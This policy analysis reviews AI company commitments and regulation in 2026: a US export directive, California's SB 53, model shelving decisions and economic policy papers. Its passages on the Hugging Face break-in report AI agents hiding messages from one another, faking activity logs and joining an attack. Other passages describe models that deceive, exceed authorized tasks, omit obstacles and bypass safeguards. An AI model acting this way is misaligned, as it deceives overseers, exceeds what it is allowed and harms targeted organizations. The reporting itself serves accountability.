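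Meta has no CAISI agreement on record and put its effort into the White House accord instead. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, cites a Semafor report that Zuckerberg circulated a first draft of the commitments before the chief executives met Trump. A company has much more control over a voluntary pledge it drafts than over a law. But Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", which leaves room for binding rules later.

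### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Cooperating with government testers did not protect Anthropic from a sudden order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes how the US government, the UK institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and three days later the Commerce Department's order effectively took it off the market.

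Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability.

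The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. It required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national, including those on its own staff, could use either model. It gave no details of the security concern but threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

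The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

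Both grounds require an export, and it isn't obvious that there was one. Fable's users send prompts over the internet and get answers, but never receive the model's weights or source code. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

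The government's best reply involves distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories do this. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulations don't count merely potential access to a technology as a release. They also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The essay concludes that the directive's legal backing "appears novel and uncertain".

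Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that worry to justify a license requirement covering every foreign person in the world. House members also questioned the order in a June 18 letter, citing its implications for American competitiveness and future AI development (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

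On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside. Three days later the department let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1. The directive lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Because it was withdrawn a week after the lawsuit began, the department's legal authority to issue it was still in doubt when the dispute ended.

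Anthropic made concessions to get the models back. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed to watch for security problems, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models. In its own post, Anthropic also commits to giving the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assigning staff to work alongside government testers, and providing computing power for their research. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often.

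Fortune (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That term could cover far more than one software flaw, and it gives other developers little idea of how to avoid a similar order.

The bypass was probably not very dangerous. Anthropic tested several other models and found that all, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from Fable, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Commerce Department's own evaluators disagreed with the reasoning behind its order.

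Two days before the directive, Anthropic had asked Congress to let the government block dangerous models. It obeyed the directive but argued that such a power belongs in a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This was consistent with the framework it had published in June, which would let an agency act only on one of four listed violations. A report by Amazon was neither Anthropic's own risk assessment nor a finding by its independent evaluator.

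The same limits would have been harder to defend if Amazon had found a way to unlock all of Mythos's hacking abilities through Fable, because the agency would have had to wait while hundreds of millions of people could still use the model.

The directive probably also influenced other companies. Mayer Brown reports that on June 26 another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared the partners' names with the government. The developer had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight, so it had good reason to doubt that the request was optional, even though Trump's executive order had disclaimed any licensing only weeks before.

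### Complying with SB 53

Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) calls it the first from a major AI company. The plan covers how Anthropic evaluates and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 partly because the law would formalize what the company already did, so complying early was consistent with its position and probably not very costly.

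The public can't see everything the companies do to comply. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The default is every three months, but the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page quotes the law as allowing another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses.

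At a hearing on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law, Mission Local reported. She doubted what the state could verify but did not accuse any company of a particular breach.

A more specific accusation had come in February, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the model reached the high-risk threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework, and that OpenAI then claimed the framework's requirements did not apply. OpenAI disputes that reading. A search up to early December 2026 found no enforcement action over the model. The dispute illustrates the law's main difficulty. A company writes its own framework, so when the wording is unclear, the state has to prove that the company made a promise it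 denies making.

The Hugging Face break-in tested the law's incident rules. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. Two legal researchers, Arnold and Llerena (2026), had been more cautious in July. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, they noted that without actual harm, such as an injury, only the law's clause on deceptive models could apply. They thought the break-in arguably fell outside the clause's exception for tests that provoke deception, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. They expected the increased risk of catastrophe to be the hardest element to prove. They also couldn't determine whether the models had deceived OpenAI, because public reports didn't yet show whether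 the agents had tried to hide their actions.

METR supplied some of the missing facts in late August. Working with Redwood Research, it found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the shared message board, and 700 joined the attack. These findings make it much easier to argue that the models deceived OpenAI, although the state would still have to show an increased risk of catastrophe.

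Snow gave the state's conclusion before METR published its report. A reporting rule should produce the kind of information in that report, but SB 53 requires companies to report an incident only once someone already knows a good deal about it.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

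California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the incident. His office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that he had subpoenaed OpenAI and that his department was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws. In the same week, he said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). The investigation concerns incidents caused by OpenAI's models, so it could lead to a case under another law even if SB 53's reporting duty did not apply.

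OpenAI has disclosed more than SB 53 seems to require. Duball reports that by September 30 it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organizations. The notices went further than the rule Lehane had proposed three weeks earlier, because they also covered cases in which OpenAI's models may have made an online service less available or had otherwise harmed a website. But OpenAI sent them while it was under investigation in California, so they don't show what it would disclose if it weren't.

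SB 53 rests on the idea that companies should design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report by thirteen authors at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, defends this approach. It lists several choices California faces in putting the idea into practice, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework should be and how to sort incident reports. Unless California makes clear how much detail it requires, a company could publish a very thin framework and still plausibly claim to comply.

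### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

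This is the strongest example of a company following its stated policy to its own disadvantage. On September 9, Lehane had written that OpenAI would "slow or stop" work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. OpenAI had done something similar with the first Astra model. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls, after finding that the model might be capable of sophisticated cyberattacks on its own.

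OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to wait. News of the decision came on September 28, the day before the White House accord and in the same week as Bonta's subpoena. Releasing a more deceptive model at that time would have been very hard to explain. OpenAI may also have had a legal reason, because under SB 53 California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. OpenAI set the standard and judged whether the model met it, so outsiders can't tell how badly the model failed.

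OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, soon afterwards, in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. OpenAI's standard evidently allows some known faults. This is reasonable if the faults are small, but OpenAI alone decides which faults meet that description.

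Under OpenAI's June blueprint, a more reckless company could still release a model like GPT-6.1 Astra after a bad CAISI evaluation.

### Anthropic's pause commitments

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which would have applied even if its competitors carried on. The decision became part of a public campaign against the company in November. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

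The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signers. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. The signers range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

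Anthropic's best defense is Amodei's argument that a careful company near the front can improve the whole industry. On this view, if Anthropic stopped alone, it would lose its influence and others would continue the dangerous research.

That argument has some force, but it applied equally when Anthropic made the commitments. A promise to pause regardless of competitors matters mainly when the competition is close, so if Anthropic dropped it because of competition, the promise failed when people most needed it.

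Anthropic has since voluntarily accepted other limits, including embedded evaluators and the 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Outsiders can check these limits more easily, but neither would stop the company from training a dangerous model. Amodei's September promise to slow down "as much as necessary" is closer to the old commitments, but it includes no criteria for when slowing down would be necessary.

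SB 53 would let a company make this kind of change as long as it published and justified the new version of its safety framework. Companies other than Anthropic have also changed course. The Future of Life Institute warned that many frontier developers were quietly walking back their safety commitments, KQED reported.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On October 20, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

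METR was much more critical of the evidence. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's June framework would make this kind of review a legal requirement, and this review is a good argument for doing so. Without it, readers of the public report could not have learned about the weaker monitoring. METR still agreed that the overall risk was low, but the public report made one of Anthropic's main defenses look better than it was, which the framework is meant to prevent.

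The review also shows that the framework might do little about a weak risk report. Even if Congress had already enacted it, METR's opinion that the evidence was far from adequate would not have established any of its four violations, and Anthropic could have kept releasing models based on the same report.

This would be tolerable while the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. But METR's main reason for accepting Anthropic's conclusion becomes less reliable as models become more capable, and a model might already be in use by the time an evaluator found a significant risk. Congress could fix this by letting the agency demand better evidence when an evaluator finds a risk report inadequate.

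If Anthropic had only wanted praise, it could have looked for a more lenient reviewer. METR's criticism is just as useful even though Anthropic may also have hoped to show legislators that its own proposal was practical.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research much narrower terms for their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI praised their report but noted that it contained little about OpenAI's organizational failures.

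On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The three published an open letter on October 8, and OpenAI answered the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, but did not say what information it meant. According to Korbak, OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). He said that "talking to METR" was his job. One of the three had been OpenAI's point of contact with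 METR and Redwood during the investigation, according to Duball.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have been doing his job when he talked to METR and still have sent something that OpenAI's policies did not allow. A company has good reasons to protect details of its unreleased models and its security, especially after an incident like this one. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI acted fairly without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were.

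Even if OpenAI followed its own rules, the firings could make outside evaluation harder. Less than three weeks before the news broke, Altman had promised to bring embedded evaluators into the company. Those evaluators will need employees to explain how the models behave and where the safeguards fail. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak in ways that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI". Anthropic has proposed giving evaluators the right to question staff, but this would face the same problem unless the law also specified what employees could tell them without risking their jobs.

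## Policy papers on job loss and sharing the gains

Outsiders can compare what a company says about testing with the models it releases or holds back, but they can't yet compare its statements on jobs with its actions, because most of what the companies propose would need an act of Congress. The main evidence on jobs is one policy paper from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, plus some research money and endorsements of a bill on labor data.

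Both companies think that AI may move income from workers to the owners of capital and that government should prepare to share the gains. Anthropic ties its proposals to the unemployment rate and reviews the evidence for most of them. OpenAI's list is looser. OpenAI presents higher taxes on capital and a national investment fund as ideas to consider now, while Anthropic mostly reserves such measures for a labor market far worse than today's.

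### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic (2026) published its Economic Policy Framework in June, alongside its framework on testing. The economic framework sets out what the US government should do if unemployment is about 5 percent, about 10 percent, or higher than ever before. It doesn't forecast how many jobs AI will eliminate.

The unemployment rate is a practical trigger because the government already publishes it every month and nobody has to prove that AI caused a particular layoff. But it misses people who have stopped looking for work or who keep their jobs on worse pay. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and labor's share of national income too, though it sets no thresholds for them. The top unemployment threshold is unclear because Anthropic doesn't say whether it means the US peak of nearly 15 percent in April 2020 or the peak of about 25 percent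 in the Great Depression.

| Unemployment | Anthropic's main ideas, June 2026 | Related ideas on its October 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants, licensing reform, tax credits for keeping workers | Training grants, tax incentives for retention and retraining |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, aid for hard-hit industries, basic-needs payments, limits on the pace of displacement | Adjustment assistance for workers who lose jobs to AI |
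| Above historical peaks | Longer income support; basic income, public stakes in AI and new taxes as candidates for study | Sovereign wealth funds, value-added tax, taxes on computing or tokens |

In every scenario, Anthropic wants to start with better statistics, a small government unit to track AI's effects industry by industry, and modern systems for paying unemployment insurance. Many states still use old systems that took months to deliver emergency benefits in the pandemic and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

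If unemployment is about 5 percent, Anthropic's main proposal is an investment account for every American. The federal government already puts starting money into accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend these accounts to young adults starting work and people in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults, who could withdraw money for retraining or relocation. The accounts can now hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants to let them hold stakes in AI companies.

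Anthropic acknowledges that these accounts would do little for someone who loses a job soon. An account that started with $1,000 and grew by 7 percent a year (both figures are illustrative) would hold about $1,145 after two years and $7,600 after thirty. Anthropic says the accounts have to start before the disruption to be worth much when people need them.

The framework allows AI companies to donate shares to the accounts or the accounts to buy them, and the cost to the companies would depend on which happened. If companies had to donate shares, their current owners would give up part of the business. If the accounts bought shares, the owners would gain millions of new customers for their stock, and Anthropic was preparing to sell its stock to the public.

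For this scenario, Anthropic also favors grants for training programs tied to particular employers and industries, and federal money for states that make licensed occupations easier to enter. About 24 percent of US workers hold a license or certification. Companies that adopt AI could also get tax credits for moving workers into substantially different roles, though Anthropic warns that these credits can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud.

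At about 10 percent unemployment, Anthropic gives priority to unemployment insurance. A 1970 program already extends benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but it can start late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making the extension automatic and uniform across states. It cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic that found longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work.

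Anthropic would add monthly payments for people whose benefits have run out and for new entrants who can't find a first job after a documented search. Unemployment insurance generally depends on having worked, so a graduate who never gets hired would otherwise receive nothing. People who took jobs in fields with shortages, such as health care and child care, could receive more.

The least conventional idea for this scenario is for government to manage how fast firms displace workers. Anthropic says it would support regulations and incentives for this if they applied uniformly, because a firm that slows down alone loses business to its rivals. Amodei made much the same argument about AI development in September. The framework doesn't specify the rules, and a limit on layoffs would affect employers very differently from a subsidy for gradual change.

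National thresholds also work poorly when job losses are concentrated in one occupation. If AI eliminated a third of translators' jobs while national unemployment stayed at 5 percent, translators might get wage insurance and training. But the aid designed for hard-hit industries is part of the scenario with 10 percent unemployment.

If unemployment rose above historical peaks, Anthropic would consider extending benefits further and gradually replacing payments based on past wages with a common minimum. It also wants much more public investment in work such as teaching and care. It suggests studying other mechanisms, including universal basic income, sovereign wealth funds that invest in AI, and partial worker ownership of AI companies, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" among these.

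The possible sources of revenue are higher capital gains taxes, broad consumption taxes, and levies on AI use, which could be based on tokens, computing or revenue. Anthropic looks beyond existing taxes because the US taxes labor more heavily than capital. For example, if an economy produces $100, with $60 going to workers and taxed at 25 percent, and $40 going to owners and taxed at 15 percent, the government collects $21. If output grows to $120 but workers' income falls to $48, the same tax rates raise $22.80. Revenue rises slightly but falls from 21 to 19 percent of the economy, while many more people need help.

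### What changed after the 2025 list

Several of these ideas first appeared in Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a list of nine options drawn mainly from outside economists and policy groups. Anthropic said at the time that the proposals didn't necessarily represent its own positions. The exception was faster permitting for data centers and power lines, which it had long advocated.

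By June Anthropic had adopted training grants and tax incentives for keeping workers. Its proposed aid for hard-hit industries resembles another item on the list, a version of the federal program for workers who lose jobs to foreign trade. Anthropic still had not endorsed sovereign wealth funds, consumption taxes or taxes on AI use. The June recommendations did not include permitting, closing corporate tax loopholes or a low-rate tax on business wealth, but they added capital accounts and wage insurance.

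The June framework sets no amount for trainee programs or aid to displaced workers, although the 2025 list gave figures for both. That list included a proposal by American Compass, a conservative think tank, to pay employers $10,000 a year for trainee positions. It also suggested about $700 million a year for workers displaced by automation, with later expansion possibly funded by taxes on AI revenue at very large companies.

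Anthropic also changed its treatment of AI taxes. In 2025 it discussed taxes on computing and tokens under its middle scenario, in which AI causes measurable wage declines and job losses. In June it included levies on AI use only under its most severe scenario. Anthropic had acknowledged that these taxes would directly reduce its revenue and profits, so limiting them to a more severe scenario was convenient for the company. It says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends, but it names no tax through which AI companies would do so at 10 percent unemployment.

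### The research fund and the fellowships

Anthropic also committed $350 million. The company says $200 million will go to an Economic Futures Research Fund and $150 million to a national fellowship program for early-career people who help communities benefit from AI. The research fund replaces a program to which Anthropic committed $10 million in 2025.

Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) describes a fund that could support roughly 7 to 40 projects, with most grants between $5 million and $30 million. It seeks large trials and pilots of workplace changes, retraining, income support, public investment, and ways to give workers a stake in AI's growth. In one suggested project, a "fire drill", a state would rapidly expand selected training programs to see whether they still worked at a much larger scale. Others would test long-term unconditional income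 or guaranteed jobs.

These trials could fill gaps in the framework. Anthropic says there is little evidence on who would ultimately bear the cost of different AI taxes. A token tax might reduce AI companies' profits, or the companies might pass it on to customers, including small businesses. This matters to a legislator deciding whether such a tax would fall on those who gain most from AI.

### A wage-insurance example

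Wage insurance is the easiest of these proposals to show in dollars. Suppose a worker loses an $80,000 job and takes one that pays $56,000. If the program pays half of the $24,000 difference, the worker receives $12,000 a year and has a total income of $68,000 before tax.

The 50 percent rate is an example. Anthropic says only that payments should be temporary and capped, and that government should fund them. A $10,000 annual cap would leave this worker with $66,000 a year. When the payments ended, the worker's income would drop to $56,000 without a raise or a better-paying job.

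Wage insurance is meant to make a lower-paid job worth taking, since long spells without work can do lasting damage to a career. Anthropic cites US evidence that it raises employment and pays for itself through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher income tax revenue. Anthropic calls results from Canada and Germany less encouraging.

Whether the program pays for itself depends on how much sooner people return to work. Say our worker would otherwise collect $500 a week in benefits, and will pay $200 a week in tax once employed. Each week of earlier work is worth $700 to the government, so a year of payments, $12,000 in total, would break even if the worker started about 17 weeks sooner than without the program. If the worker would have taken the same job at the same time anyway, the government doesn't recover any of the $12,000, although the money still helps the family.

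Wage insurance also pays nothing to people who can't find work. It could work well for an accountant who moves into a lower-paid office job in a healthy economy. But if thousands of displaced accountants compete for the same jobs, employers might offer less, knowing that the government will make up half the difference. Anthropic nevertheless wants a more generous version at the highest levels of unemployment, when fewer people could qualify.

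### OpenAI's "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age"

OpenAI's workforce blueprint (2025) said that some jobs would disappear, and that the truth lay between forecasts of mass job loss and forecasts of an imminent productivity boom. OpenAI released *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) on April 6, 2026, two months before Anthropic's framework. The paper argued that small policy changes would no longer be enough, and called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

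OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* has eleven ideas about the economy and nine about safety and governance. The paper doesn't tie the economic ideas to scenarios, so it's often hard to tell which ones OpenAI wants soon and which it would keep for a crisis.

OpenAI's proposed **public wealth fund** would invest in AI companies and in businesses using AI. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes the paper as leaving policymakers and AI companies to determine together "how to best seed the Fund". Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers* made the plan sound firmer than it was by describing a fund seeded by AI firms.

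Altman has elsewhere suggested paying for such a fund by having companies above a certain valuation hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, so its annual contribution would be about $21 billion. Divided among roughly 340 million people in the United States, that is about $63 each in shares, and the cash returns on those shares would be much smaller. To give everyone $1,000 in shares a year, the levy would have to cover companies worth about $13.6 trillion, so the idea could produce significant sums only if it reached many large companies besides the AI labs.

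**Taxes on capital.** OpenAI suggests relying less on taxes on labor income and more on taxes on capital. *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026) quotes possibilities that include higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, on corporate income, and on "sustained AI-driven returns". OpenAI would also explore taxes related to automated labor. It gives no rates and doesn't choose among these options. Taxing AI-driven returns would require working out which profits came from AI, whereas a corporate tax would apply to any profitable company.

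OpenAI wants government to encourage employers and unions to try a four-day, 32-hour week without cutting pay. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*, the trials would keep output and service levels constant, and successful ones could lead to a permanently shorter week or more paid time off. Workers would have to produce 25 percent more per hour to do 40 hours' work in 32. AI might make that possible in some offices, but a nursing home would still need night staff. An employer with the same gain could instead cut a fifth of its staff, which is why OpenAI wants incentives.

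**Automatic safety nets.** OpenAI wants government to measure AI's effects on wages and employment and expand support when those effects pass "pre-defined thresholds" (quoted in Energy Connects' *OpenAI Advocates Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending for New AI Era*). The support could include cash, training and wage insurance. People would get help without waiting for Congress to agree on an emergency law, but officials would have to separate AI's effects from those of an ordinary recession. Anthropic's proposal avoids that problem because its trigger is based on unemployment, and it gives rough numbers.

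**Portable benefits.** Health care, retirement savings and training would follow workers from job to job. This would help people insured through their employers, who could otherwise lose both income and coverage when they lose a job. Workers could also leave a declining occupation more easily before a layoff. OpenAI doesn't say how much employers, workers and government would each pay.

OpenAI also proposes giving workers a formal say in how employers use AI, expanding jobs in care and education, and financially supporting unpaid caregivers. Anthropic's framework contains similar ideas about care work. Other OpenAI proposals would benefit the company's business more directly, including a "Right to AI", help for people who start AI-powered businesses, and faster expansion of the electric grid.

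### OpenAI's June agenda and its grants

In its June 3 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) is more cautious about labor policy. It supports worker training, AI literacy, regional centers that connect employers with colleges and unions, and programs to help small businesses adopt AI. It also supports "workforce transparency measures" that would show how AI is changing work and help people find new jobs.

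OpenAI ends by saying it will work with policymakers on a more ambitious agenda that "contemplates" portable benefits, tax changes, public wealth funds and automatic safety nets, which is weaker than saying it supports them.

The same agenda calls for "industry-neutral and predictable" taxes and incentives in the places where companies build data centers. A government could treat data centers like other property and still tax AI companies' profits separately. But the proposal suggests that OpenAI would oppose a special local tax on data centers, even though it has said it wants AI's gains to pay for public programs.

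In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects, some of them on safety. OpenAI provided $1 million in total, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The $1 million total equals the smallest single grant that Anthropic's research fund will make directly.

Several of the grants cover details missing from the April paper. The Tax Foundation will compare ways of taxing an economy with less labor income. The Progressive Policy Institute will design portable benefits and "livelihood insurance" that starts when an occupation changes broadly, which could help the translators in the earlier example. Through a joint commission with Urban, the American Enterprise Institute will link signs of disruption to policy responses prepared in advance. The projects last six months and will report in 2027.

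### Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI

Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed a labor bill, the Workforce Transparency Act, which Democratic Senator Mark Warner and Republican Senator Ted Budd introduced on April 30, 2026. Fred Humphries, who leads Microsoft's US government affairs, said that better data was critical to understanding productivity gains and new jobs, as quoted in Warner's *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026).

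Meta, Amazon and xAI are not on Warner's list of supporters, but that doesn't show that they oppose the bill or have no views on labor policy. Musk has suggested "universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government", according to findings in a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders. The phrase implies payments well above a basic minimum but includes no amount or funding source. This is Musk's personal idea, and there is no evidence that xAI has lobbied for it.

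### Bills on data, benefits and taxes

Senator Mark Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a one-page summary, starts from the premise that AI is now mainly changing jobs rather than eliminating them. Under the act, AI companies could voluntarily send the Labor Department aggregated data on which tasks people use AI for, where they use it, and how this changes over time. The department would publish the data in a form that protects privacy.

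Usage data is useful but doesn't measure layoffs. If an AI company reported that accounting firms had doubled their use of its model, the government still wouldn't know whether those firms had dismissed accountants, hired more, or finished their work faster.

Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) describes an earlier bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make certain large companies and federal agencies report AI's effects on their workforces, including layoffs and new hires. The bill's sponsors cited Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs. A search found no AI company that had endorsed the bill.

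Anthropic's framework calls for "reporting requirements for AI labs and firms", which would cover Anthropic too. This is closer to the mandatory bill than to the voluntary one Anthropic endorsed. Anthropic might object to the mandatory bill's details. It emphasizes measures that are easy to observe, such as how much people use AI, and an employer could easily misreport whether AI caused a layoff, either to look innovative or to avoid criticism. But Anthropic could support mandatory reporting and ask Congress to fix those details.

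New York legislators passed a similar measure for private employers. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) reports that supporters were urging Governor Hochul to sign it.

Democratic senators have also put one of the companies' shared ideas into a bill. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would set federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, up from a maximum of 26 now. This extension resembles Anthropic's plan for 10 percent unemployment and OpenAI's automatic safety nets, so the companies could endorse the bill without changing their published views.

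Tax bills would be a stronger test of those views. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes a proposed tax that would fund work on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a proposed federal trust fund for workers and communities that the companies gaining most from AI would have to pay into. Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, praised the bill in Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), but his support doesn't commit Microsoft.

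Both bills appeared in September, after the two companies' papers, so support for studying a token tax or rebalancing the tax system should not be read as support for either bill. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for an AI sovereign wealth fund blurs a similar distinction, between discussing a proposal and supporting it, by naming OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of the concept. OpenAI did propose a public fund, but the words attributed to Anthropic match its 2025 list, where it discussed other people's proposals without adopting them.

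### The objections to the papers

Most of the criticism below was aimed at OpenAI's paper, though much of it also applies to Anthropic's. The complaint that the proposals are vague is the easiest to verify, because OpenAI specified no tax rates, no size for the wealth fund and no thresholds for the safety nets. By contrast, *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centers, chips, data, AI products and automation, and identifies who would pay each group of taxes and which levels of government could adopt them.

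OpenAI replies that it meant to start a discussion and that democratic institutions should make the choices. Altman called the paper a starting point and not a prescription, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). That is a reasonable defense of a first paper, but it becomes less convincing with time because legislators now have bills that OpenAI could support, oppose or try to amend. Quartz notes that many of the ideas had circulated in Congress for years, so OpenAI didn't have to wait for somebody to work out the details.

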